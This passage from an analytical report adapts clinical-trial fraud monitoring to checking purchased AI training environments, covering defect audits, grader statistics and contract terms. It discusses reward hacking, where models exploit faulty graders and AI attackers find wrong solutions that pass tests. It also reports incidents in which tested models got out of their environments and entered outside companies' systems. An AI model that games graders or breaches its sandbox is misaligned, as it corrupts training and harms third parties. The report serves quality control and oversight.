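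The consent results don't prove that 29% of the women had surgery without agreeing to the trial, because some may have given consent that nobody dated or kept on file. But even a perfect analysis of the treatment and outcome data would not have revealed the problem with consent.

A sponsor can address part of this problem by having sites enter the date of consent in the database. A program could then have found the 210 late signatures by comparing that date with the date of surgery. But the site supplies the date, and a false date before surgery looks the same as a true one. Someone still has to read at least a sample of the forms, either during a visit or from scanned copies. Scans cost less but expose patients' names and signatures to more people. The check also has to come early, because a sponsor can correct a wrong blood pressure years later but cannot obtain consent for an operation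 that has already taken place.

### Intent

Statistics cannot establish whether someone meant to deceive, even when the data are certainly wrong. In December 1990, an NSABP auditor reported that St. Luc had supplied follow-up information on two patients who were already dead. The Cancer Letter quotes his memo as finding "no evidence of intentional falsification". The intent became clear after the same auditor found the files labeled "vrai" and "faux" a month later and Poisson admitted the falsifications in writing on 8 February 1991.

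Venet and colleagues describe a trial in which an audit had found that staff at one site filled in information patients were supposed to provide. When the researchers compared the averages of all variables across sites, that site lay furthest from the rest. Two other sites were almost as extreme, but the analysis could not show whether their staff had done the same. Venet and colleagues recommend an audit to find out.

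Researchers who examine published trials have the same problem. Levayer and colleagues analyzed spine surgery trials, found no evidence of systematic fraud, and suggested that readers could generally assume the trials were genuine. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* replies that published data can reveal errors, impossible values and patterns inconsistent with randomization, but that only an investigation can determine their cause. It therefore advises against concluding either that these trials were fraudulent or that they were not. That advice is right for a single trial, where a normal result is weak evidence of honesty, but an anomaly can still raise the probability of fraud enough to justify an investigation.

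Proschan and Shaw (2020) show in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials* that even ruling out chance is extremely difficult without knowing how the variables correlate. Suppose that two treatment groups match so closely on each of ten variables that chance would produce such a match only one time in ten. The probability of all ten matches is one in ten billion if the variables are independent, but close to one in ten if they all measure nearly the same thing. This problem mainly affects outsiders who see only published tables. A trial sponsor can estimate the correlations from individual patients' data, but still has to find out why the data are wrong.

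Official findings of misconduct also depend on intent. An official of the US Office of Research Integrity told the University Times that clearing someone doesn't mean there were no problems, only that any problems did not amount to intentional misrepresentation. In lecture slides also titled *Fraud in Medical Research*, the epidemiologist Ted Colton concludes that statistical methods can help confirm fraud but are not enough to detect it on their own.

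Establishing intent usually requires a for-cause audit, which can be slow and expensive. The federal investigation of Poisson took nearly two years. The Cancer Letter's *US Sues St. Luc Hospital For Grant Funds* reports that the US government later claimed $200,000 from the hospital for investigating the misconduct and $250,000 for reanalyzing the data. Together, the two claims equaled 44% of the roughly $1 million the hospital had received for enrolling 1,511 patients. The reanalysis did not change the trials' main conclusions.

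A sponsor can often correct a few wrong values by checking them against the original documents, without paying to investigate why they are wrong. It needs to know whether the errors were deliberate when it decides whether to trust the rest of the site's data, including entries that look normal.

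## Applying the comparison to suppliers of training environments

The idea that suppliers of environments can be treated like trial sites is an inference from the similar positions of AI developers and trial sponsors. The evidence on detection rates and false alarms comes from hospitals. The audits of environments described below looked for faulty tasks but did not compare suppliers.

### How developers buy environments

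More than 35 companies sell environments, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). Most have fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. A copy of a shopping or delivery website, where a model practices clicking and typing, often costs about $20,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Other suppliers hire former lawyers and bankers to invent workplaces. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation* describes a fictional pillow manufacturer whose staff have salaries and personal lives, and a fictional lawsuit with more than 100 documents.

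AI developers buy environments in different ways. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers and requires them to use specific sandbox frameworks, the software in which the environments run. They believe that OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers and that research teams at Google DeepMind each choose their own environments.

Many suppliers sell the same environment to several developers. An exclusive sale costs four to five times as much. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that Chinese developers have bought the same products as American developers because first versions are often faulty and another buyer's choice suggests that a product works. According to Inc. Russia, the nine-person supplier Halluminate says that four of the five big American developers of closed models are paying customers. A fault at one small firm can therefore affect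 several developers' models. Acquisitions can also reduce the number of independent suppliers. For example, Deeptune agreed to sell itself to its larger competitor Mercor.

Buyers specify how hard the tasks should be. Training compares better and worse attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One said a buyer might discard a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

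### What goes wrong

In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W describes common faults, drawing on years of reading models' attempts, including work on Google's Gemini. A simulated customer database may return old data after the model has changed a record, so the model makes a sensible decision based on wrong information and receives a low score. A customer support environment may reward the model for marking a complaint as resolved even if the customer still has the problem. Some environments return a default value when a request takes too long, which hides the failure. Others don't reset fully, so one attempt affects the next.

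Auriel W's rule of thumb is that if the environment itself fails in more than 5% of attempts, the developer should repair it before blaming the model. The rule comes from one practitioner's account, which contains no counts by supplier, but a larger audit found many of the same faults.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model in 147 environments. Every one to three days, the researchers checked the records of between 10,000 and 100,000 of the model's attempts. They measured how often attempts ended in a technical failure, looked for many attempts with exactly the same score, searched for suspicious actions and reconstructed the three best attempts in each environment. They confirmed each finding in the original logs before acting on it. In total, they made 305 fixes to 114 environment repositories, the collections of code behind the environments.

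| Fault | Repositories fixed |
|---|---|
| Part of the reference answer was visible to the model | 60 |
| Technical failures ended attempts | 49 |
| Wrong grading or broken tasks | 34 |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| A judging model failed to return a usable verdict | 11 |

The categories overlap, and they sort faults by mechanism, so the counts don't show whether some suppliers were worse than others. But the audit closely resembles central statistical monitoring, because it compared large numbers of routine records and then investigated the unusual ones. Zarov and colleagues found many kinds of fault in the attempts before finding them in the code.

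One researcher told Barber and Denain that many suppliers use AI to write copies of websites that are too buggy to be useful for training. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of tasks were feasible in web environments generated by a language model. Three rounds of automated checks and repairs raised the share to 90.7%.

Graders can reward unfinished work or reject correct solutions, and *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) gives examples of both. The type of error matters as much as its frequency. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that random grading errors mostly slow learning. But if the model can learn to trigger an undeserved reward, training may stall or collapse even when the error is rare at first. A supplier with few exploitable faults may therefore do more damage than one with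 many random errors, so ranking suppliers by a single defect rate could favor the worse one.

### How many tasks are defective

Most purchased tasks are secret, so the best-known figures on defects come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for measuring models. Benchmarks are a different product from training tasks, but both combine instructions with graders.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a reported fault in open-source software. Three experts reviewed each task before its release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that required details the instructions did not mention. That rate does not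 apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose tasks that models often failed. If all the other tasks were sound, the overall rate would be about 16%.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter picked out 286 tasks for two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. An independent auditor quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the share at 15 to 24%. That auditor counted only unsolvable tasks, whereas OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests accept incomplete work.

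*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that the benchmark's maintainers eventually repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, using 404 hours of engineers' time. Rajan then had an AI model attack 100 tasks from the repaired version, and 23 still accepted a wrong solution.

The problem extends beyond software. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems written and checked by mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update addressed errors in 42%, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

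Purchased tasks could be better or worse than these. A buyer can reject them before paying, but outsiders can't examine them and report errors. The audits do show that expert review before release can miss many faults.

They also show how much a defect rate depends on the people who measure it. The gap between OpenAI's two reviews of the same SWE-bench Pro tasks would amount to about 13 defects in a delivery of 200 tasks. The rate also depends on the reviewers' rules. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that had passed weak tests but failed stronger ones. The share judged truly wrong fell from 69% to 48% as the researchers revised their rules. A developer that compares suppliers should therefore use the same reviewers and rules for all of them and hide the suppliers' names from the reviewers.

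### Matching the parts

| In a trial | In the purchase of environments | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Supplier | Weak, because suppliers do different work |
| Patient | Task | Partial, because many tasks can share one template |
| Measurement | Record of an attempt, with its score, errors and running time | Strong, because the buyer can produce it |
| Protocol | Specification | Good within one contract, weak between contracts |

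A supplier cannot invent attempt records in the way a hospital can invent the measurements it sends to the sponsor. The hospital takes those measurements itself, whereas the buyer's model makes the attempts, on computers that the buyer can control. But the supplier usually writes the grader, and a bad grader produces a wrong score even if the rest of the record is accurate.

Tasks are less independent than patients. A single copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, so one bug can spoil them all. Coding environments more often contain only one task each. Two suppliers that each deliver 200 tasks may therefore provide very different amounts of independent evidence.

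Repeated attempts at the same task add even less information. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which grading failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight attempts at the same task, although shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation. The earlier formula for correlated data gives a variance 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.7 times as large as for independent attempts. Eight attempts therefore provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and 1,600 attempts at 200 tasks about as much as 340.

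"Fraud" also has to be defined differently for suppliers, because a trial site should never invent a patient, but a supplier is expected to invent fictional companies for its tasks. A developer needs to know whether the task is possible, whether the grader is right, and whether the supplier did the work it claims to have done. One interviewee, for example, worried about contractors who let a language model write their tasks.

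### Suppliers deliver different things

All sites in a trial follow the same protocol, but developers often pay suppliers for different kinds of tasks. If one supplier builds copies of delivery websites and another writes legal cases, their tasks will differ in length, success rate and grading even if both do excellent work.

Rajan's audit of two public training sets gives an example of such an innocent difference. Both sets consist of software repairs that had passed their tests. Rajan compared the repairs with the official fixes by running both on extra inputs. In SWE-smith, 41% of 873 repairs behaved differently from the official fixes only on inputs that the task description did not mention. In R2E-Gym, 59% of 485 did. Comparing the two shares directly gives a z-value (the gap divided by its standard error) of about 6, which would look like overwhelming evidence of a problem.

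The difference has a harmless cause. In SWE-smith's tasks, the model undoes a small inserted bug, which leaves little choice in how to write the repair. R2E-Gym's tasks come from real software changes that programmers could have written in many valid ways. The two sets have similar shares of wrong repairs, which is the measure that matters. AI reviewers judged 6.9% of the SWE-smith repairs and 5.4% of the R2E-Gym repairs to be wrong, a gap with a z-value of only 1.1. No person checked the reviewers' judgments, so these rates are uncertain, but they show why a developer should not treat every large difference as a fault.

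Adjusting for difficulty can hide faults, because a broken task often looks like a hard one. The audit of SWE-bench Verified found its high rate of faults among the tasks that models often failed. If a developer measures difficulty by success rate and compares suppliers only on equally "difficult" tasks, it will compare one supplier's broken tasks with another's hard ones. The adjustment then removes some of the evidence of the fault, as adjusting for country would have in the trial with the bad thermometers.

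Having too few suppliers is another obstacle. With twelve equally large suppliers, the mixed-effects model can flag one that is extreme enough. But if the developer divides them into three fields of four suppliers each, the model can't flag any of them at the 5% level, however bad they are. If each field has only one supplier, no statistical model can separate the supplier's effect on the results from the field's.

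The comparison should work best for products that several firms build to nearly the same specification, such as copies of websites. The frameworks Anthropic requires may also help by making technical records comparable even when the tasks are not, much as the case report form does in a trial.

A developer could also compare the task writers within one supplier. Forty people who write accounting tasks to the same instructions resemble forty trial sites more closely than forty suppliers do. The comparison would help suppliers with quality control, which they already find hard. But it requires the supplier to record who wrote each task, and it can't reveal a fault in the shared instructions, because every writer would follow them.

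### Running the same task again

To check whether a strange result was real, a developer can run the same model on a task as often as it likes and submit an identical attempt to two graders, whereas a trial sponsor can't treat the same patient twice. These checks make up for much of what the comparison between suppliers loses.

To tell whether a task's unusual results reflect chance or a real difference, a developer can have the model attempt the task again and judge it only on the new attempts. This avoids the regression to the mean that made follow-up in trials hard to evaluate. It accounts only for chance in the model's attempts, however, so a small sample of tasks may still be unrepresentative of the supplier's work.

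Repeated failure doesn't prove that a task is broken. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 27% chance of failing all of 64 attempts, and an 8% chance of failing all of 128. The developer can partly check whether a task is broken by running the supplier's reference solution. *ProbeAgent* (2026) reports that the reference solutions passed in all nine audited environments that every tested model had failed.

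A reference solution can pass a test that rejects every other correct answer. Such tests were the most common fault in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. To find them, the developer needs a correct solution written by someone who has not seen the reference. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees recommended getting such a blind solution whenever the model's success rate on a task is zero. An expert's time costs more than another run of the model, so developers should request blind solutions mainly for tasks that remain suspicious after the automatic checks.

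Automated comparisons can be cheap. The extra tests for Rajan's audit of SWE-smith cost about $46 in AI model fees, or five cents per examined repair. By contrast, repairing SWE-bench Pro took an average of 33 minutes of engineers' time per task in the benchmark. At that rate, 200 tasks would take about 110 hours.

The result still depends on the model that makes the attempts. In Rajan's study of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, one AI attacker found wrong solutions that passed the tests for 22% of the tasks, and a newer attacker found them for 58%. Gupta and Joshi also cite a grader that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A developer should therefore test all its suppliers with the same model over the same period, and repeat the checks on old tasks when it trains a new model.

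### Tests that carry over

**Grader disagreement.** The developer can score the same attempts with the supplier's grader and with a second one, so differences in the tasks or the model's ability can't explain the gap. If the supplier's grader accepts *b* attempts that the second rejects, and rejects *c* that the second accepts, a simple test of whether one grader is more lenient is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

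Suppose the developer scores one attempt at each of 400 tasks and finds that *b* is 30 and *c* is 10. The value of z is 20/√40, or about 3.2, which is strong evidence that the supplier's grader is more lenient. This doesn't prove that the supplier's grader is wrong, because the second grader may be too strict. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, two configurations of the same software for checking mathematical answers disagreed on 49.9% of rewritten answers that were all equivalent to the reference. Someone therefore has to look at a sample of the disagreements to see which grader is wrong.

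Agreement among graders is also weaker evidence than it seems. Nine leading AI judges made such similar errors that together they provided about as much information as two independent votes. A developer can learn more from graders that work differently, such as a test program and a human expert.

**Reward spread.** The test for too little variation can also be applied to scores, though low variation has different causes there. Zarov and colleagues found that 53 of 225 attempts in one environment got exactly the same score, because a single constant answer earned it. Scores can also cluster when the grader rounds so coarsely that good and mediocre attempts receive the same score, or when the tasks are too easy or too hard for the model.

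When a grader scores the same attempt repeatedly, the developer wants the same score every time. *ProbeAgent* reports 225 replays of reference solutions across 72 environments that used AI judges, and the verdict never changed. If the replays were independent, the verdict could still change in up to 1.3% of cases. The result also shows only that the judges were consistent, and a consistent grader can give the same wrong score every time. In a separate sample of 20 environments from the same project, six had a wrong expected answer or an unclear output format.

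A supplier with a contract for 200 tasks can save money by making 50 of them near-duplicates of others, with only the names and numbers changed. The search for duplicate patients in clinical trials can be adapted to find these, because a computer can easily compare all 19,900 pairs of tasks. Similar wording is often legitimate, since good tasks may share an environment and standard instructions. A better check is to take an attempt that solves one task and see how much has to change before it solves the other. If replacing a few names is enough, the second task probably adds little for training.

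The developer should also compare the tasks it buys with those from other suppliers and with public benchmarks. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some SWE-bench Verified tasks or their solutions from memory. If a supplier copied such tasks, the model may already know them, and training on them could inflate its benchmark scores.

**Missing and failed runs.** Missing values in a trial correspond to attempts that end without a valid score. A high rate of these points to a fault in the environment, but overloaded servers on the buyer's side can also cause it. The buyer can check for this by running other suppliers' environments on the same servers at the same time.

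As in a trial, a fixed limit needs to allow for sample size. An environment that really fails in 3% of attempts has about an 8% chance of exceeding Auriel W's 5% limit in a sample of 100. Failures recorded as zeros are more dangerous than those recorded as missing. Zarov and colleagues warn that developers can retry or discard lost attempts, but when an environment returns a zero after a technical failure, the model trains on a false result. An unusually low failure rate combined with many zeros is therefore suspicious, much like a trial site with no missing values.

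### Tests that don't carry over

Most attempt records have no equivalent of human digit preference because their last digits depend on the scoring formula. Testing for digit preference could still be useful when people grade attempts by hand on a long scale.

Tests for weekend visits also fail, because computers run attempts at any hour. Tests for implausible correlations and for patients too close to the average are meant to detect invented data, even though a supplier building a fictional workplace is supposed to invent its data. These tests could help a buyer judge whether an invented company is realistic, but an unrealistic company isn't evidence of misconduct.

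Comparing average scores is of limited use for suppliers, because an unusual average may only mean that the customer ordered harder tasks from that supplier.

### Common reference tasks

A developer can make suppliers more comparable by giving several of them the same specifications. For example, it could ask five firms to build the same 20 accounting tasks, including the graders. It would then run the same model on all 100 tasks and have the same reviewers check them for faults. If one supplier's versions differ from the other four suppliers' versions on most of the specifications, the difference can't be due to the assignment.

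The developer can also compare the graders directly if the specification fixes the form of the answer. The developer collects correct and incorrect answers to each task, submits them all to the five graders, and measures each grader's false acceptance and false rejection rates. The correct answers should include several valid approaches, since a set built only from the reference solution would not reveal which graders wrongly reject other approaches.

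At $200 to $2,000 per task, having five suppliers each build a version of 20 reference tasks would cost between $20,000 and $200,000. A large buyer could afford this, especially since it can still use some of the versions for training.

However, a sample of 20 tasks can reveal only large differences. Suppose a normal supplier has a 10% defect rate, and the developer investigates any supplier with at least five defects in the sample. About 4% of normal suppliers would reach this threshold by chance. A supplier with a 30% defect rate would reach it 76% of the time, but one with an 18% rate would reach it only 28% of the time. With 100 tasks and a threshold of 16 defects, the chance of catching the supplier with the 18% rate rises to about 74%, but the developer must check five times as many tasks.

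Suppliers should not know which tasks are reference tasks. If they do, they can assign their best people to those tasks, and the results will be a poor measure of their ordinary work. The developer can reduce this risk by drawing the specifications from normal orders and mixing the reference tasks into each delivery. Suppliers that share contractors or talk to one another may still recognize them.

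The method also reveals the developer's plans to more firms. Barber and Denain report that some developers build environments themselves partly to keep their training priorities confidential. The method works only where several suppliers have the right skills, since a firm that copies websites can't suddenly write a realistic legal case. It would therefore be most useful in larger fields, such as coding and office software. Even in these fields, an ambiguous specification can lead every supplier to make the same mistake, so someone should also check the reference tasks against an independent expert's solution.

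### A supplier with 36 defects in 200 tasks

Suppose a developer's suppliers have an average defect rate of 10%, and a review finds 36 defects in 200 tasks from one of them. The expected number is 20. If every task had the same independent 10% chance of being defective, the standard deviation would be √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 4.2, and

$$z = \frac{36-20}{4.2} \approx 3.8$$

A gap this large in either direction would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 comparisons. But ordinary suppliers differ from one another, as trial sites do. With ρ at 0.02, the beta-binomial formula multiplies the variance by 1 + 199 × 0.02 = 4.98. The standard deviation rises to 9.5 and z falls to 1.7, which is below the usual cutoff of 1.96.

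| ρ | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.01 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.02 | 9.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 14.0 | 1.1 |

The table uses values of ρ from the usual range for hospitals, and the value for suppliers could lie outside that range. A developer could estimate ρ from its own suppliers, but with only a dozen, the estimate would be rough, and one very bad supplier would inflate it.

Reviewing more tasks would not raise z to 1.96 either, even if the supplier delivered a million at the same 18% defect rate. With ρ at 0.02, the true defect rates of ordinary suppliers have a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points, and 18% is only 1.9 of these standard deviations above the average.

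The developer still has good reason to act, because the value of 3.8 is strong evidence that this supplier's defect rate is above 10%, provided that the defects are independent. The value of 1.7 means only that such a rate may not be unusual among suppliers. In a trial, the second comparison often matters more, because hospitals can differ for legitimate reasons, such as having older patients. But broken tasks are unacceptable even if other suppliers deliver them too, so a contractual limit on defects is more useful than a comparison with other suppliers. The comparison is better suited to measures with no obvious correct value, such as running time or how often graders disagree.

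Before drawing conclusions about the supplier, the developer should check whether the 36 defects have a common cause. If 30 of them come from one faulty template, they are closer to one mistake than to 30, and the z-value of 3.8 greatly overstates the evidence. The supplier may be able to fix all 30 in an afternoon. If the 36 tasks have unrelated faults and different authors, poor quality control is the more likely cause, and the unreviewed tasks probably contain many more defects.

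## Records, audits and sanctions that statistics depend on

A developer can find out whether 36 defective tasks have a common cause only if the supplier recorded who wrote each task and from which template. Trial sponsors also depend on records to explain a flag. Much of the evidence against Poisson, for example, came from files at his hospital. Trial rules require hospitals to keep such evidence and show it to outsiders, and the FDA can bar investigators who submit false data. A developer that adopts only the statistical methods may get flags that it can't resolve.

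### Source records

EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European edition of the ICH text, sets the standard for source records. Staff should record each event when it happens, and each entry should show who made it. Anyone who corrects an entry should leave the original visible. The hospital keeps the records for the legally required period or until the sponsor no longer needs them, whichever is longer. On request, the hospital gives monitors, auditors, ethics committees and regulators direct access to the records.

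These rules matter most after statistical monitoring flags a site. If blood pressures at a site hardly vary, an auditor can check who took them, when, and whether anyone changed them later. An investigator can falsify these records too, but a convincing chart needs entries by several people over several months, so faking one takes more work and involves more people who might reveal it.

The equivalent records at an environment supplier would be drafts of the task, earlier versions of the grader, the reference solution and the reviewers' notes. A developer can run the task again, so it needs these records less often than a sponsor needs patient charts. But a new run can't show whether the author copied the task, broke a ban on using language models, or ignored a colleague's warning about the grader.

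If suppliers object that authorship records expose their workers, they could identify each task writer by a code instead of a name, as hospitals do for patients. The developer could then compare writers without learning who they are.

### Responsibility for contractors

A sponsor may transfer any of its work to a contractor, but under the guideline it keeps ultimate responsibility for patients' safety and the reliability of the data. The two sides should document their agreement before the work starts, and anything the agreement does not specifically transfer stays with the sponsor. The sponsor should also oversee important work that the contractor passes to a subcontractor. The contractor has to manage quality and report incidents that might affect patients or results.

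The FDA inspects sponsors to check whether they meet their obligations. In fiscal year 2024, it classified 99 inspections of sponsors and contract research organizations and found violations in 16, according to its *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics*. Failure to ensure proper monitoring of the trial was among the most common observations.

Barber and Denain describe no comparable duty in the trade in reinforcement learning environments. A developer still has a practical reason to accept one, because if its model learns to cheat from a bad grader, the developer is left with the faulty model, whoever is at fault under the contract.

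### Inspection and disqualification

US law requires trial sites and sponsors to give FDA inspectors access to their paper and electronic records, the systems that hold them, and the relevant facilities. FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025) explains that protections for trade secrets still apply. The agency inspects to check the data behind an application or to follow up a complaint, and it periodically inspects places with continuing work, such as laboratories and ethics committees. It does not always announce its visits.

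Most inspections of investigators end without serious consequences. The FDA classifies an inspection as "voluntary action" if the violations found were too minor for the agency to act on, and as "official action" if they significantly affected patients' rights or safety, or the reliability of the data.

| Fiscal year | Investigator inspections | No action | Voluntary action | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
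| 2020 | 544 | 429 | 110 | 5 |
| 2021 | 437 | 350 | 82 | 5 |
| 2022 | 504 | 408 | 87 | 9 |
| 2023 | 681 | 536 | 136 | 9 |
| 2024 | 609 | 484 | 110 | 15 |

Over the five years, 1.5% of these inspections led to official action. The FDA's figures don't include the number of investigators who run trials, so they don't show how likely an investigator is to face an inspection.

Inspections of all kinds under the FDA's Bioresearch Monitoring program rose from around 650 in fiscal 2021 to over 1,000 in fiscal 2024, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends*. This was a recovery from a longer decline. Citeline's *US FDA’s Bioresearch Monitoring Program Should Evaluate Hiring And Retention Strategies* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the numbers of inspections and inspectors had fallen since 2017. GAO also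 found that inspectors were frustrated because the FDA's drugs center downgraded their recommended classifications. The counts of official action therefore depend partly on the center's judgment, though it may often be right.

In *An FDA Analysis of Inspected Entities After Receiving Official Action Indicated Letters*, Jung, Swann and colleagues (2021) examined 2,248 inspections for which the FDA's drugs center sent letters between October 2010 and September 2015. Only 104 of the letters called for official action, and 80 of those followed for-cause inspections, which are prompted by a specific suspicion. Official action followed about 1.3% of the 1,803 inspections conducted to review applications for new products, compared with about 18% of the other 445. Inspections prompted by suspicion were therefore much more likely to find serious violations, but almost a quarter of the official-action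 letters followed inspections that no specific suspicion had prompted.

The FDA began disqualification proceedings against ten of the 95 investigators who received these letters, and disqualified eight. Many others stopped running trials without being disqualified. Of the 90 investigators whom Jung and colleagues could follow up, 63 no longer ran trials regulated by the drugs center. This is weak evidence that the letters drove them out, because the study had no comparison group and earlier research suggests that many investigators leave trial work anyway. Among the 27 who continued, follow-up inspections found no violations by 16 and less serious violations by 11.

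FDA's *Clinical Investigators* describes the current disqualification rules and introduces a public database that shows the status of each case. The agency can disqualify an investigator who repeatedly or deliberately breaks the rules or submits false information. It first invites the investigator to explain, and offers a hearing if it rejects the explanation. A disqualified investigator cannot receive experimental drugs or devices, or run any study that supports an application for a product the FDA regulates. The agency can also agree to lesser restrictions or later reinstate the person.

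The ban used to be narrower. In 2009, GAO's *Oversight of Clinical Investigators* pointed out that someone disqualified over drug trials could still run device trials. Similarly, if a developer's research teams each choose their own suppliers, as Kourabi and Patel believe Google DeepMind's do, a supplier dropped by one team could still sell to another.

Investigators are rarely disqualified. Gawrylewski, in an old article for *The Scientist*, counted more than 100 cases in 40 years. *Investigator Responsibilities in Clinical Research* explains that the FDA also publishes its warning letters so that sponsors don't unknowingly hire offenders. These public records probably help more with background checks and deterrence than with removing large numbers of bad investigators.

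### Contract terms for environments

Developers have no inspectorate to rely on, so they would have to obtain similar rights by contract. It is unknown how many already do. Barber and Denain report prices, exclusive deals and desired success rates but do not mention audit rights, retention periods or notice of subcontractors, though confidential contracts may contain such terms. The terms below are proposals modeled on the trial rules.

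| Proposed term | Nearest trial rule | Use to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Source code of every grader | Access to source records | Finding tests that reject valid answers or accept empty ones |
| Coded authorship and version history | Traceable entries and corrections | Tracing defects to a writer or template |
| Sample attempts with comments | Access to performance data | Checking that the supplier tested its own work |
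| Notice of subcontractors | Oversight of subcontracted work | Finding suppliers that share the same workers |
| Replacement of defective tasks | Corrective action | Recovering part of the loss |
| Access for an independent auditor | Direct access for auditors | Checking the other records |

Some buyers may already have the grader's code, because suppliers often deliver an environment as a container, a package that holds the software and everything it needs to run. But if a supplier runs the grader on its own servers and returns only a score, the buyer can't read the code, and the supplier can change it without telling anyone. A version history protects against this only if the supplier can't rewrite it. The buyer could ask for a copy of the history with every delivery, or have a third party store one.

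Sample attempts would address the common complaint that suppliers don't read what models do in their environments. A supplier that has to comment on 20 attempts must read at least those 20. The comments would also show whether its staff can tell a failure of the model from a failure of the environment, the distinction behind Auriel W's failure limit.

Requiring suppliers to notify the buyer of subcontractors protects the comparison between suppliers. Buyers hire large data-labeling firms partly for their ability to staff a project quickly. If two of these firms hire the same freelancers, the buyer will see their work agree and may mistake that agreement for evidence of quality.

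Replacing defective tasks compensates the developer for only part of the damage. The startup Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. For 36 defective tasks, that comes to about $86,000, while a refund of $200 to $2,000 per task would total $7,200 to $72,000. The developer may also have to discard a training run. A small supplier could hardly accept liability for that, so letting the developer withhold payment until the checks are complete seems more realistic.

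Suppliers will probably resist an outside audit more than any other requirement, because their records may reveal what other customers are buying. Under the clinical trial rules, inspectors see everything but must protect trade secrets. An auditor could similarly read all of a supplier's records but report only the kinds of findings that both sides had agreed on beforehand. If several developers buy the same environments, one audit could serve them all, which would cut the cost and spare the supplier repeated visits.

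### The Irregular incidents

In May 2026, a Gemini model entered the systems of three outside companies during a test of its security skills. The Israeli contractor Irregular ran the test for Google in an environment built to evaluate models rather than train them. Irregular also works for Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

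Google attributed the incident to a bug in the testing environment that gave the model access to the internet. It said that the model had mistakenly treated the real companies as part of the test and had stopped in all three cases. Irregular described the problem as "the same issue that was already reported", according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Meta had disclosed that one of its models entered an outside organization's systems, which Engadget also attributes to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Neither article quotes Meta on the cause. TechRadar reports that Irregular was also testing Anthropic's models when they escaped the test environment.

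Statistical comparison would have been little help here. If a contractor uses the same faulty setup for every customer, the customers' results will agree, and a developer with only one contractor for such tests has no other contractor to compare it with. A fixed rule, such as an alarm whenever a model contacts any system outside the test, could have worked, as could an audit of the setup before the first run.

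An advantage of sharing a contractor is that it can warn all its customers at once. Irregular says it notified all relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed that it heard from Irregular then, about two months after the incident. A contract could require the contractor to send such notices within days to every customer with the same setup.

Google notified the affected companies and changed the testing process with Irregular, but thought the incidents did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm. The trial guideline uses a broader test, under which a sponsor should notify the regulator or the ethics committee of problems likely to significantly affect patients' safety or the results, whether or not anyone has come to harm.

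These incidents can't show how often contractors make such mistakes, or how often training environments contain them. They do support the principle from clinical trials that buyers should check a contractor's work themselves. Several large companies relied on one specialist, and none is known to have found the fault before its model got out.

### Incentives

A supplier paid per accepted task has a reason to do only what the acceptance check requires. One founder told Barber and Denain that the only limit on the company's revenue is how hard it is to add tasks of the required quality. Such a firm could sell more if its customers relaxed their standards.

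Suppose a supplier charges $1,000 per task and would spend $300 to repair a defective one. If the developer reviews a random 5% of tasks and gets a refund only for each defect it finds, the supplier's expected loss per unrepaired defect is $50 (5% of $1,000), so skipping the repair is profitable. If the contract instead applies the sample's defect rate to the whole delivery, each defect found costs the supplier the price of 20 tasks, and the expected loss rises to $1,000. Even if reviewers miss half of the defects, the expected loss is $500, which is still more than the cost of repair.

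The drawback is that the deduction depends more on luck. The sample from a delivery of 200 tasks contains only ten, and a single defect among them costs the supplier $20,000. Pooling the samples from several deliveries before calculating the deduction would be fairer.

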